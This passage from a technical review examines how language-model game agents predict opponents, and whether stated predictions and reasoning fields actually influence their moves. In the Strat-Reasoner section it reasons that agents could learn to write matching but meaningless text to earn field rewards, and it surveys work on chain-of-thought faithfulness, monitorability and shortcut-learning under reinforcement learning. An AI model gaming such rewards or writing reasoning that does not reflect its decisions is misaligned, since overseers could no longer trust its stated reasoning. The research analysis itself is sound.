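where r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. A guess counts as validated once V reaches 0.7. Successive correct predictions raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so a new guess needs four in a row. A single miss then undoes the validation. Even a guess with a long perfect record drops from nearly 1 to about 0.4, and the model goes back to writing alternatives. That suits opponents who change strategy, but it also makes the system doubt a good guess about an opponent who is partly random.

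Hypothetical Minds drops a guess about the opponent if its predictions stop being correct. Strat-Reasoner's template has no such check within a game, so its OpponentIntent field can be wrong on every turn without any consequence for the next.

Step 4 separates prediction from decision less fully. In the two-player versions of these games, the model predicts the opponent's move and chooses its counter in the same answer, as it does with a template. Cross and colleagues combined the two because they considered the counter straightforward once the prediction was made. Only the guess about the opponent's strategy is passed from one call to another. The call that produces the decision also receives the history of duels, which is enough on its own to suggest paper against an opponent who has played rock ten times.

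The most relevant experiment compared a version that did all its reasoning about the opponent in one call with a version that used a separate call for each step. Neither version scored its guesses. Separate calls did consistently better, which favours separating the steps, although they also give the model more room to write at each one. Scoring the guesses improved the results further.

Cross and colleagues also ran a baseline that makes a plan and then acts on it, but has no component for modelling the opponent. It is otherwise identical to the full system. The table gives the average reward per episode over five episodes against each opponent.

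| Game and opponent | Plan, then act | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, always rock | 15.6 | 50.5 |
| Running With Scissors, counters the player's last move | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, usually cooperates | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, usually defects | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 42.2 | 52.5 |

The gain is very large against the simplest opponent in the table, but against the one that counters the player's last move, it is well within the standard errors of about five points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, modelling the opponent helped against tit-for-tat, whose moves depend on the player's, but made no difference against the two opponents with fixed patterns of play.

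Rewards in Running With Scissors were near zero or negative while the system was looking for a good guess, and high once it had validated one. We would expect this if the later steps rely on the guess. But by the time a guess has led to four correct predictions, the model has seen at least four more duels, and a player with no written guess might have improved over those duels too.

### A graph of the opponent's reasoning

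*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the forecast from the move more strictly. Its system represents the opponent as a graph in which arrows lead from the opponent's observations to its action, sometimes through an intermediate idea such as a belief. Cao, Xu and colleagues developed the system mainly with GPT-4o. In one of their test games, a variant of the guessing game described earlier, five players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 0.8 times the average wins the round.

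The graph begins with an arrow from every observation straight to the action. After each round, one model call generates an explanation of why the opponent might have chosen its number. A second reduces the explanation to a single chain, for example from last round's average to the opponent's estimate of the coming average to the number. A third checks whether the intermediate idea is already in the graph under another name. The program counts how often each idea comes up and keeps only the two most frequent.

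To make a forecast, the program works through the graph from observations to action. At each node, it calls the language model with the values that feed into that node and similar examples from past play against the same opponent, and the model infers the node's value. In a last call, the program gives the model the predicted numbers, describes them as coming from an expert, and instructs it to think about strategy in light of them and make a decision. The program saves the inferences as future examples only if the final prediction is correct.

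The intermediate ideas are this system's nearest equivalent to OpponentIntent, but the system checks them only indirectly. When a prediction is correct, the system stores every inference behind it, even if the opponent arrived at the number in some other way. The frequency count has a similar weakness, since an idea may recur only because the model tends to propose it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's behaviour.

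They added the components one at a time and measured prediction deviation (the average percentage by which the forecasts missed the opponents' actual numbers) and win rate (the share of rounds won) in the number game.

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 43.0% | 4% |
| Direct arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| Intermediate ideas added | 27.1% | 51% |
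| Rare ideas removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| Stored examples added (full system) | 25.3% | 61% |

Equally good players would each win about 20% to 30% of rounds, since everyone who ties for closest wins. The plain model is a very weak baseline, apparently because its opponents were copies of GPT-4o that reasoned step by step while it did not. The last two improvements are small compared with the 11-percentage-point margin reported for the full system. The full system uses about 36,000 tokens per game even with a finished graph, compared with 4,400 for the plain model. A fairer comparison is with a method that reasons recursively about what the other players believe, which used 25,000 tokens. Averaged over all types of opponent, that method won 45% of rounds and the full system won 53%.

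The system also did better than its rivals in Undercover, a word game in which one player secretly has a different word from the others. It did so both as that player and as one of the majority.

### Better forecasts, better moves?

In the ablation, forecasts and results improved together, but not proportionally. Adding direct arrows cut the prediction deviation by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 15, while adding intermediate ideas cut the deviation by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32.

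Part of the explanation may be the way the paper measures error. What matters in this game is the average of the other players' numbers. If the other four average m, a player who allows for its own effect on the average should name x such that

x = 0.8 (x + 4m) / 5, which gives x ≈ 0.76m.

Suppose all four opponents choose 25, so the best answer is 19. Forecasts that are 25% too high for two opponents and 25% too low for the other two still give the right average, but forecasts that are 25% too high for all four lead to an answer of about 24. The prediction deviation is 25% in both cases.

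A second experiment suggests that how a model uses its forecast also matters. Cao and colleagues gave two weaker models the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built up. Llama 3 8B then had a 45.8% error in predicting the opponents' numbers and won 31% of rounds. A Mixtral model had a 65.2% error and won 27%. The plain GPT-4o in the table had a lower error than either, at 43.0%, but won only 4%. Either nearly all its errors were in the same direction, or it did not use its predictions to choose a suitable number.

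The second possibility points to a general objection to opponent modelling. A forecast only describes the other player, so a further step has to revise one's own strategy. Here that step is a short calculation, which the system leaves to a model told only to take the forecast into account. The ablation has no version in which code multiplies the predicted average by 0.76. Such a version would separate the quality of the forecasts from the model's skill in using them.

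### Letting code choose the reply

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, used a simple calculator for part of the decision. They gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, two worked examples of how to search through a game's outcomes and compare their values. For larger games, the model could run part of the search in a new call with its own prompt, and it could use the calculator to compute an average or find the option with the highest value.

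The method assumes a naive opponent, who treats the model's choice as random. With the Battle of the Sexes payoffs given earlier, this opponent expects (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5 points from football and (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 from ballet, so the forecast is ballet. The model then compares only the outcomes in which the opponent chooses ballet. In those, it earns 7 points from ballet and none from football, so it chooses ballet.

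With the worked examples, the model found the best response in all 35 simultaneous two-by-two games, compared with 17 when it was told only to think step by step. When it had to do everything in one context, its accuracy fell as the number of players or actions grew. Splitting the search across calls restored accuracy to 100%.

Because the instructions told the model what kind of opponent to assume, these scores measure the step from forecast to move, not whether the forecast would fit a real opponent. Against the partner who alternates between football and ballet, the calculation above would predict ballet every time and match the partner's choice in half the rounds, no better than GPT-4 did without a forecast.

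The planner that Kang tested leaves the final choice to a simulation. The model reads the history of play and predicts which strategy from a fixed list the opponent is following. The simulation then plays each of the model's own candidate strategies against the predicted one and selects the one that earns the most. This procedure kept both players cooperating where social chain-of-thought failed. A different prediction leads to a different move whenever the best reply differs, so the decision step is certain to use the prediction.

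Naming a single strategy discards the model's uncertainty, and Kang proves a limit on what this can cost. Let p(g) be the probability that the model's belief gives to strategy g, and scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If the model draws g at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it, its expected payoff falls short of the best response to the whole belief by at most

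D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

which is the chance that two independent draws would name different strategies. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.18. With 0.5 each, it is 0.5. As the model becomes surer of its opponent, the possible loss shrinks towards zero. The longer-run guarantee also needs the opponent's true strategy to be on the list. If it is missing, the simulation will still carry out a precise response to the wrong strategy.

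The comparison with social chain-of-thought changes two things at once. The planner forecasts a whole strategy instead of a single move, and it uses a simulation instead of the model to choose the reply. The experiment did not require the model to play the best response to its forecast, although Kang's proof about social chain-of-thought assumes that it does.

### Leaving the last word to the model

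Code that always plays the best response to a forecast will do so even when the forecast is wrong. In poker and similar games, this makes a player easy to exploit. A safer starting point is an equilibrium policy, which assigns a probability to each action and does not depend on who the opponent is. The player then departs from that policy only to exploit a known weakness.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give a model both ingredients. An algorithm computes the equilibrium policy in advance. Separate code compares the opponent's public actions with a set of typical styles, such as cautious or aggressive, and works out how probable each style is. With b_all for the belief based on the whole history and b_cur for the one based on the last ten games, the belief in the prompt is

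b = 0.85 b_all + 0.15 b_cur.

One reason not to ask the model for this estimate was that its answers can vary too much to be a good input, however well the next step uses them. In a small poker game called Leduc Hold'em, Chen and colleagues found that a model's free-form estimate of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

The model itself decides whether to depart from the equilibrium, and no rule checks that the evidence justifies it. One of the paper's examples is from Liar's Dice, in which players take turns raising a bid about the hidden dice until somebody challenges. The equilibrium policy gave one bid a probability of 31.3% and a lower one 29.3%. The opponent was probably the conservative type, which raises by small steps and rarely challenges, so the model chose the lower bid to leave itself room to challenge later. The opponent raised, the model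 challenged, and it won. Chen and colleagues present this as a departure from equilibrium, but the equilibrium policy would have made the same bid almost as often as its most probable one. The written reason fits the move well, but the bid would be unsurprising even without that reason.

Removing the belief from the prompt is more informative. The table shows how much the average payoff per game fell when the researchers removed each component. The third component is a set of reminders, drawn from similar past games, of things the model may have overlooked. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prizes.

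| Component removed | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Belief about the opponent | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Reminders from past games | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| *Payoff of the full system* | *1.14* | *0.49* | *2.74* |

The belief evidently affected the model's choices in Goofspiel, where it accounted for about a third of the payoff. In Liar's Dice, adding only the belief to a plain model barely changed the payoff, from 0.217 to 0.200, while adding only the equilibrium policy raised it to 0.394. The test also favoured the belief, because the opponents played the kinds of style it was designed to recognise. Results against other game-playing systems were more mixed. The full system lost to Hypothetical Minds by 1.65 per game in Leduc Hold'em, drew with it in Liar's Dice and beat it in Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice, the full system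 used about 11,000 tokens per game, compared with 544,000 for Hypothetical Minds.

To test whether a system uses a belief, changing its content is better than removing it, because the prompt keeps the same form and length. *EpiAgent*, the design that guesses the opponent's private information before choosing an action, reports interventions on its beliefs in bargaining and Kuhn poker, and concludes that the beliefs contribute to the choice of action. Kuhn poker suits this kind of test because a player who holds the queen and faces a bet should call if the opponent has the jack and fold if the opponent has the king. A planning step that uses the guess should therefore choose differently when the guess changes from one card to the other.

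Each guess is scored against the opponent's next move, so the score can serve as a reward in training but cannot influence the move just made. Training alternates between the prediction and planning steps, so the planning step learns to act on the guesses it will actually receive. This training may be why the planning step uses the guesses, and it limits what the interventions show about an untrained model that is given a forecast in its prompt.

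## Training a model on its own intent and prediction fields

EpiAgent trains a model on guesses that the opponent's next move can confirm or refute. Strat-Reasoner, by He and colleagues, also uses what the opponent wrote. It trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score usually comes from the result of the game. He and colleagues object that the result arrives late and can't show whether poor reasoning or a poor move was to blame, so they add a score for the intent and prediction fields on every turn.

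Each game has two separate agents, both starting from Qwen3-4B, one that moves first and one that moves second. The agents play each other, and each learns only from its own turns. The three games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and MiniHanabi, a small cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own.

### From three comparisons to one number

For a response at turn t, a judge compares three fields with something from the opponent.

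| Comparison | Field in the response | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Past | OpponentIntent | The opponent's MyIntent at turn t − 1 |
| Recursive | OpponentPrediction | The opponent's MyPrediction at turn t − 1 |
| Future | MyPrediction | The opponent's move at turn t + 1 |

MyIntent earns no score for the model that writes it. It serves only as a target for the other player.

The judge is the original Qwen3-4B. It receives a short description of the game and the two pieces of text, without the position, and returns a similarity score from 0 to 1. The field score is the average of the three:

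S = (S_past + S_recursive + S_future) / 3.

Some positions make the opponent easier to read than others, so a score of 0.6 may be good on one turn and poor on another. To allow for this, the model writes two responses to the same position, and training normalises each score within the pair:

A_cot = (S − mean of the pair) / standard deviation of the pair.

Only one response continues the game. For the game result, training adds up the rewards from this turn to the end, R, and subtracts the average for players in the same role:

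A_return = R − mean R.

The combined advantage is A_return + 0.2 A_cot. A positive advantage makes the whole response more probable, including the free-form reasoning, the fields and the move. A field that matches the opponent's text therefore also reinforces the move in the same response, even if the two are unrelated.

### One turn with invented scores

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe writes two responses, A and B, to the same position.

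| | Past | Recursive | Future | S | A_cot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +1 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1 |

The game continues from A, and the first player wins, which is worth 1. If the average for first players is 0.4, A_return is 0.6 and the combined advantage is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The same win after B would have given 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A loss after A would have given −1.4 + 0.2 = −1.2, because the 0.2 for good fields is too small to offset the loss.

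With only two responses, normalisation preserves which one scored higher but not the margin. Scores of 0.60 and 0.59 would have become +1 and −1, just as scores far apart would, so a judge's slight preference for one wording would have counted as much as a strong one. He and colleagues chose pairs because larger groups required many more resources and improved play only a little.

The balance between the two terms can also shift during training. Correct play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw. If nearly every game in a batch is drawn, A_return is close to zero, and the field score determines most of what the model learns.

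In the future comparison, the judge checks both responses against the same main game, which saves playing out a second one. If A takes the centre, B takes a corner, and the main game continues from A's move, the judge compares B's forecast with the opponent's reply to the centre. B could predict the reply to its own move perfectly and still score badly.

### Results against bots

He and colleagues tested each agent in the role it had trained for, using more than 500 games for each result. The opponents were tree-search programs, which simulate many games before each move, and bots that play an equilibrium policy, exact in Kuhn poker and approximate in Leduc Hold'em. MARSHAL is an earlier method that trains a model of the same size by having it play itself, without modelling the opponent's reasoning. The table gives normalised scores, with the first player's score before the second's in competitive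 games. An asterisk marks a game that Strat-Reasoner had not trained on.

| Game and opponent | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | 65.2 / 69.6 | 73.5 / 81.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | 66.8 / 69.0 | 76.1 / 81.2 | 77.6 / 73.1 |
| Kuhn poker, equilibrium bot | 70.7 / 70.2 | 75.1 / 73.9 | 94.0 / 90.5 |
| MiniHanabi, cooperative | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
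| Connect Four*, 10 simulations | 63.2 / 57.0 | 67.0 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
| Connect Four*, 100 simulations | 62.8 / 58.4 | 70.7 / 67.0 | 75.9 / 69.3 |
| Leduc Hold'em*, equilibrium bot | 61.4 / 56.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| SimpleHanabi*, cooperative | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

Strat-Reasoner improved on the untrained model in all fourteen results, by about 22% on average. It trailed MARSHAL in two of them, as second player against the stronger tic-tac-toe program (73.1 against 81.2) and as second player in Leduc Hold'em (66.6 against 69.2). Several of its leads were three points or less, a difference that chance could produce in 500 games.

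The largest leads are in Kuhn poker and, for the first player, against the weaker tic-tac-toe program. That program is also He and colleagues' example of a validation opponent, used during training to decide when to stop, which may have raised the score against it. The first player's lead over MARSHAL is 17.3 points against the weaker program but only 1.5 against the stronger one.

Results against these opponents depend more on sound play than on insight into the opponent. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four have no hidden information, and an equilibrium bot has no weakness to exploit, so a player can only avoid its own mistakes. The Hanabi games depend more on reading a partner, and the lead over MARSHAL there is about three points. He and colleagues report game scores but not how often MyPrediction matched the bots' next moves.

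### What the ablation isolates

He and colleagues removed parts of the training signal in MiniHanabi. When they kept the template in the prompt but did not score the fields, training did not improve the model beyond baseline levels. When they scored the fields but did not normalise the scores, training became unstable and play got worse, probably because a raw score is never negative and so raises the probability of every response, however poor the match.

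The full method and the version without field scores use the same template, so the difference between their results measures only what the scores add. Measuring what the template adds would require training the same two agents on game results alone, with free-form reasoning of equal length and no fields.

MARSHAL, which learns from game results without opponent fields, is a rough substitute. It scored 77.1 in MiniHanabi, compared with 58.5 for the untrained model, so game results can evidently teach a small model this game. The version with an unscored template may have failed because the template hindered it. If so, part of the benefit of scoring the fields comes from offsetting that harm. The failure could also be due to training two agents separately or to some other difference from MARSHAL.

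*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) makes the missing kind of comparison, though with questions about characters in short stories. Two groups of models were trained by reinforcement learning. One had to state rules connecting what a character sees, believes and does, while the other reasoned freely. Stating the rules raised average accuracy by 7.2% and used fewer tokens. This is encouraging for required statements in general, but answering the story questions only requires predicting what someone else will do, whereas a player must also use that prediction to choose a good move.

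He and colleagues also varied the weight on the field score. MiniHanabi pays one point for each card played successfully, up to four.

| Weight on A_cot | Best return in training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.188 | 2.150 |
| 0.2 | 2.384 | 2.367 |
| 0.3 | 2.320 | 1.812 |

At a weight of 0.3, the agents learned to play nearly as well as at 0.2 and then got worse. He and colleagues suggest that the model came to prioritize agreement with its partner's immediate reasoning over doing well in the game. If so, matching can improve without play improving, even at a modest weight. However, the table appears to show one run per weight, and single runs can mislead. When *Why2Speak* repeated one training objective with three random seeds, the runs differed more from each other than the objectives did.

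### Text compared with text

Only the future comparison uses an action the opponent took. The other two use what the opponent wrote, which may not accurately explain why it moved.

He and colleagues give an example of the judge's scoring. A model wrote "Prevent opponent's diagonal" as OpponentIntent, and the opponent had written "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal". Qwen3-4B scored the match at 0.90, and five other models, including GPT-5, gave between 0.85 and 1.00. For this pair, at least, the small judge's score is close to those of stronger models. But the prediction doesn't specify a square or which of the two diagonals it means, so it would fit many different blocks. Without the board, no judge can determine whether there was a diagonal to block.

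Agreement of this kind doesn't require much insight, because the opponent's move is already on the board when a model fills in OpponentIntent. If the move blocks a diagonal, the model and the opponent will probably both call it a block. Both players also started from the same model, so they tend to use similar wording.

Two agents could therefore learn to write matching text that doesn't affect either agent's moves. This is an inference from the method, not something He and colleagues observed. Suppose the second player chooses its moves during free-form reasoning and then writes "block the opponent's line" as MyIntent on almost every turn. The first player can learn to write the same phrase as OpponentIntent and earn a high score. Replacing either phrase with nonsense would not change any move. Training wouldn't correct this, because once both sampled responses contain the phrase, the past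 comparison no longer favours either.

The model can take a similar shortcut with OpponentPrediction. The target for this field is the opponent's forecast of the model's move, and training pushes that forecast towards the move the model makes. As the opponent gets better at forecasting, the model can score well by writing its own intended move, without considering what the opponent believes. In the earlier tic-tac-toe example, OpponentPrediction and MyAction contained the same square. The shortcut would fail mainly when the model means to surprise the opponent, as with a bluff.

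The method doesn't directly reward collusion, since an agent gets no reward when the other correctly predicts its MyIntent. He and colleagues also have a reasonable case for using the opponent's text. Multi-agent training methods often use information that the agents won't have after training, and an opponent's reasoning can contain facts that its moves hide. In Kuhn poker, the opponent sees its own card before writing its intent, so a model has to infer something about that card to match "bluff" or "bet for value". Most of the training signal still comes from the game result, and comparing two short phrases is fairly easy for the judge.

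Simpler measures of agreement are less reliable. *ToMAS* (2026) rewards a statement about a partner's knowledge if it shares enough words with a fixed answer. A strict threshold gave almost every response a reward of zero, so training used a loose one. The final tests used a stricter threshold because a wrong claim about the partner often shares some words with the answer.

### Is a partner's reasoning worth predicting?

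In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found support for the premise that another player's thoughts contain useful information. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict a partner's reasoning, with no reward for winning. One version summarised that reasoning in words. Another produced ten internal vectors, trained to resemble the partner's internal states. The table gives average scores in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

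| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Prompted to consider the partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to write the partner's reasoning as text | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict the partner's reasoning as vectors | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's real intent and next action | 117.7 |

Knowing the partner's real plans added 23 points. Training on text added about 3, hardly more than a prompt did, while training on vectors added 12. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that stating a prediction in words commits a model to one guess about its partner, when several may be plausible. Strat-Reasoner's fields have this limitation too.

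The gap was much smaller in Decrypto, a game of coded clues. When the model had to intercept the other team's code, its win rate rose from 87.4% to 93.0% with training on text and to 93.5% with training on vectors. The Overcooked result also doesn't show how much knowing the intent alone helps, because the best-informed version received the next action as well.

### Scoring beliefs against facts

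A simulator often contains the true answer to what a model is trying to infer, so training doesn't have to rely on another player's text. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where players try to work out who belongs to a hidden team. In Avalon, a reward for identifying the teams raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 55% to 78%. Rewarding only the final result was unreliable, and in Werewolf the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.88 to about 0.38 by the end of training.

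Training on wins and losses alone was enough for one role, the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by naming a particular hidden opponent, Merlin. The Assassin improved steadily while its responses became shorter. When one inference decides the game, rewarding wins already rewards that inference, so a separate score for a stated belief may be unnecessary.

For full games, Zhang and colleagues combined the reward for correct beliefs with one for moving other players' votes. The trained side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. This gain can't all be due to better beliefs, because the reward for moving votes is close to a reward for winning. Wins and influence also kept rising late in training, when the stated beliefs had stopped improving steadily.

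A model can learn shortcuts even when its training target is factual. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for naming its most reliable peer. The model was supposed to judge reliability from the peers' past records, but it learned to exploit patterns in the current round instead.

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's stated beliefs separately from its actions. Their tasks have no opponent. The model gathers evidence, for example by lifting cups to find an object, and before each action it lists the answers it still considers possible. The simulator calculates which answers the evidence allows. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B on new versions of its training games and on two sets of unfamiliar tasks.

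| What training rewarded | Training games | Visual puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Stated belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding the belief alone did not improve the answers and made them worse on unfamiliar tasks. Adding the belief reward to the action reward made the stated beliefs more accurate but did not clearly improve the answers. In the training games, the model's lists were exactly right on 57% of turns, compared with 39% under the action reward alone.

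Another comparison in the same study is more favourable to He and colleagues. When the only other signal was a reward for the final answer, adding a language model that judged the stated beliefs raised accuracy in eight of nine settings, by 13 points on average. Sin and colleagues attribute a few of those points to simply having the model write a belief. A score for beliefs may therefore help mainly when training has no better way to judge individual steps. This is the case for Strat-Reasoner, whose only other substantial signal is the result of the game.

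### What such rewards do to faithfulness

A better-matched field could still have no influence on the move. Training that rewards only results does not reliably fix this. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such training raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off. The survey also explains that a judge can't easily make up for this because it has access only to the text, not the computation.

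*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that depend only on a model's output from rewards that depend only on its reasoning, and warns of cases where the two conflict. In one task, a model tracking coin flips under a length penalty began using abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was reasoning about.

Strat-Reasoner's field score rewards the model's reasoning. This reward supports the game result when an accurate view of the opponent leads to a better move, but has little bearing on it when the best move is the same against any opponent. The two can conflict if the opponent describes its own play badly, because the model must then choose between a useful description and one that matches the opponent's. Strat-Reasoner also penalises responses longer than about 2,000 tokens, which could push the model to shorten its reasoning.

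Direct rewards for faithful or consistent reasoning have had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded correct answers only when the reasoning supported them. Answers and reasoning agreed better, but training collapsed onto shortcuts. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), equal rewards for correctness and faithfulness often lowered both. *Why2Speak* rewarded a model when disturbing its reasoning changed its decision, but faithfulness did not improve. A model can earn that reward by relying on the presence of a reasoning section, regardless of its content.

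OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning text during training. When some of its graders saw it by accident, the company found no clear loss of useful information in the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* replied that the evidence was also compatible with serious damage. Strat-Reasoner's judge has a narrower task and gives the model no obvious reason to hide anything, but its grading of the text is deliberate and constant.

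Some training does seem to strengthen the link between what a model writes and what it decides. In the study by Sin and colleagues, untrained models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several possibilities. After training on the action reward, which did not depend on the list, they answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. *Drop the Act* (2026) filtered the reward using a probe on the model's internal states, and the amount of text written after the model had committed to an answer fell by 11% to 100%.

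*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning for carrying information about the output, and found that more of the reasoning then affected the answer. If this reward were applied unchanged to Strat-Reasoner's template, the model could easily earn it through MyAction, which already names the move. A designer who wanted the opponent fields to matter would have to measure their contribution separately, before the model writes MyAction.

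## Testing stated predictions against opponents with known rules

A forecast is easiest to judge when the opponent is a program, because the program's code fixes the probability of each move before it happens. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson test language models against such opponents in repeated hide-and-seek. They score the models' play, forecasts and reports of what the opponent believes, each against its own standard.

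### The game and its opponents

In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the reverse. A game lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50. A player who chooses by tossing a coin averages zero against any opponent. A model that scores well below zero therefore plays in patterns that its opponent exploits.

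The main opponents are six programs, three of which follow simple rules. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one learns which action has worked, and one, called win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. The other three are ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, named after theory of mind. ToM0 estimates how often the player chooses each action. ToM1 and ToM2 assume the player is also learning about them, and ToM2 reasons one level deeper than ToM1.

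For these last three, the simulator outputs two probabilities in every round: q, the probability that the opponent will choose 1, and b, the probability the opponent assigns to the model choosing 1. In a template for this game, a field like Strat-Reasoner's MyPrediction would describe q, and a field like OpponentPrediction would describe b.

Xie and colleagues treat a decision as a chain:

history → forecast of q → best response → action → payoff.

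A seeker who forecasts q above 0.5 should choose 1, and a hider should choose 0. In live matches, the model's own actions affect what the opponent does next. In other tests, the model forecasts the next move of a recorded game, so it gets the same evidence with every version of the prompt. The researchers also ran tests with prompts that included facts the model would normally have to infer.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

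The study's main measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the true q. To interpret this error, the researchers compare it with that of a constant baseline, which forecasts 0.5 in every round. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Round | True q | Forecast | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
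| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *Mean* | | | *0.065* | *0.0175* |

This forecaster predicts the more likely action in every round, but it is so overconfident that its error is almost four times that of the constant forecast. A larger error than the constant forecast's therefore shows that the stated probabilities are poor, but they may still favor the more likely action.

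The error of a constant 0.5 prediction also depends on the opponent. It is small when q, the true probability that the opponent chooses 1, stays near 0.5 and large when it doesn't, so a comparison is fair only on the same rounds. When the opponent is another language model, as in simulated nuclear crises, researchers can usually compare predictions only with its actual moves. The Brier score replaces q with 1 if the opponent chose 1 and with 0 otherwise, so a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25.

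### Why payoff does not reveal the forecast

Suppose the true q is 0.6 and the model is the seeker. Choosing 1 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round on average, and choosing 0 loses the same amount.

| Forecast | Squared error | Best response | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.0121 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.51 | 0.0081 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1521 | 1 | +0.2 |

With two actions and these payoffs, the payoff depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same action and the same payoff, although 0.99 has about 19 times the error. A forecast of 0.49 is much closer to the truth than 0.99, but it leads to the other action, which has a lower payoff.

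A player can score highly without forecasting the opponent's move. Against win-stay/lose-shift, a seeker should always choose the opposite of its own last action. If both players chose 1, the opponent lost and will switch to 0, so the seeker should choose 0. If the seeker chose 0 and the opponent chose 1, the opponent won and will stay on 1, so the seeker should choose 1. The same strategy works for a hider. A player who alternates between 0 and 1 therefore wins every round after the first, provided the opponent never deviates from its rule. If the player loses the first round, it scores 48. In one set of 20 matches against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 every time without filling in any opponent fields. The scores can't show whether the model had worked out the rule or was only alternating.

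A model's payoff can also rise while its predictions become less accurate. After one short training run, a model's average score as seeker rose from −13.7 to −4.3 while its rate of correct predictions fell from 70% to 60%. That result comes from only six matches, but Gemini showed a similar pattern in the inspection game, earning more while predicting worse than chance. Sohail and colleagues used players' choices in Rock, Paper, Scissors to estimate how often each player had adapted correctly to the opponent's level of reasoning. Among DeepSeek, GPT-5 and human players, this rate correlated only weakly with score (−0.07 to 0.18), and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

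Identifying the opponent correctly matters more when different opponents call for different moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports that a model facing a random opponent identified it with a probe-measured accuracy of only 0.26, but chose the optimal action with a probability of 0.87. The best strategy was to always defect, which the model already favoured when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the better strategy, the model had misidentified its opponent by the end of almost half of the games. It learned to cooperate in the games where it identified the opponent correctly.

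Other payoffs can make the action more informative. In Zhang and Sarkar's number game, acting on a forecast is worthwhile only if the player is very sure of it, so the choice is evidence of the player's confidence. Playing the same opponent under several sets of payoffs would narrow down the forecast further, although asking the player to state a probability is more direct.

### Live matches with and without fields

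In the structured version of hide-and-seek, the model fills in four fields: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action, its own best action and its final action. In the action-only version, it writes only its final action. The table shows how the fields changed the average score per match, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and opponent | Change as seeker | Change as hider |
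|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 against ToM2 | +1.7 (−1.2 to 4.5) | +9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) |
| Qwen3.6-35B against ToM2 | +2.1 (−1.0 to 5.4) | −1.0 (−6.9 to 5.2) |
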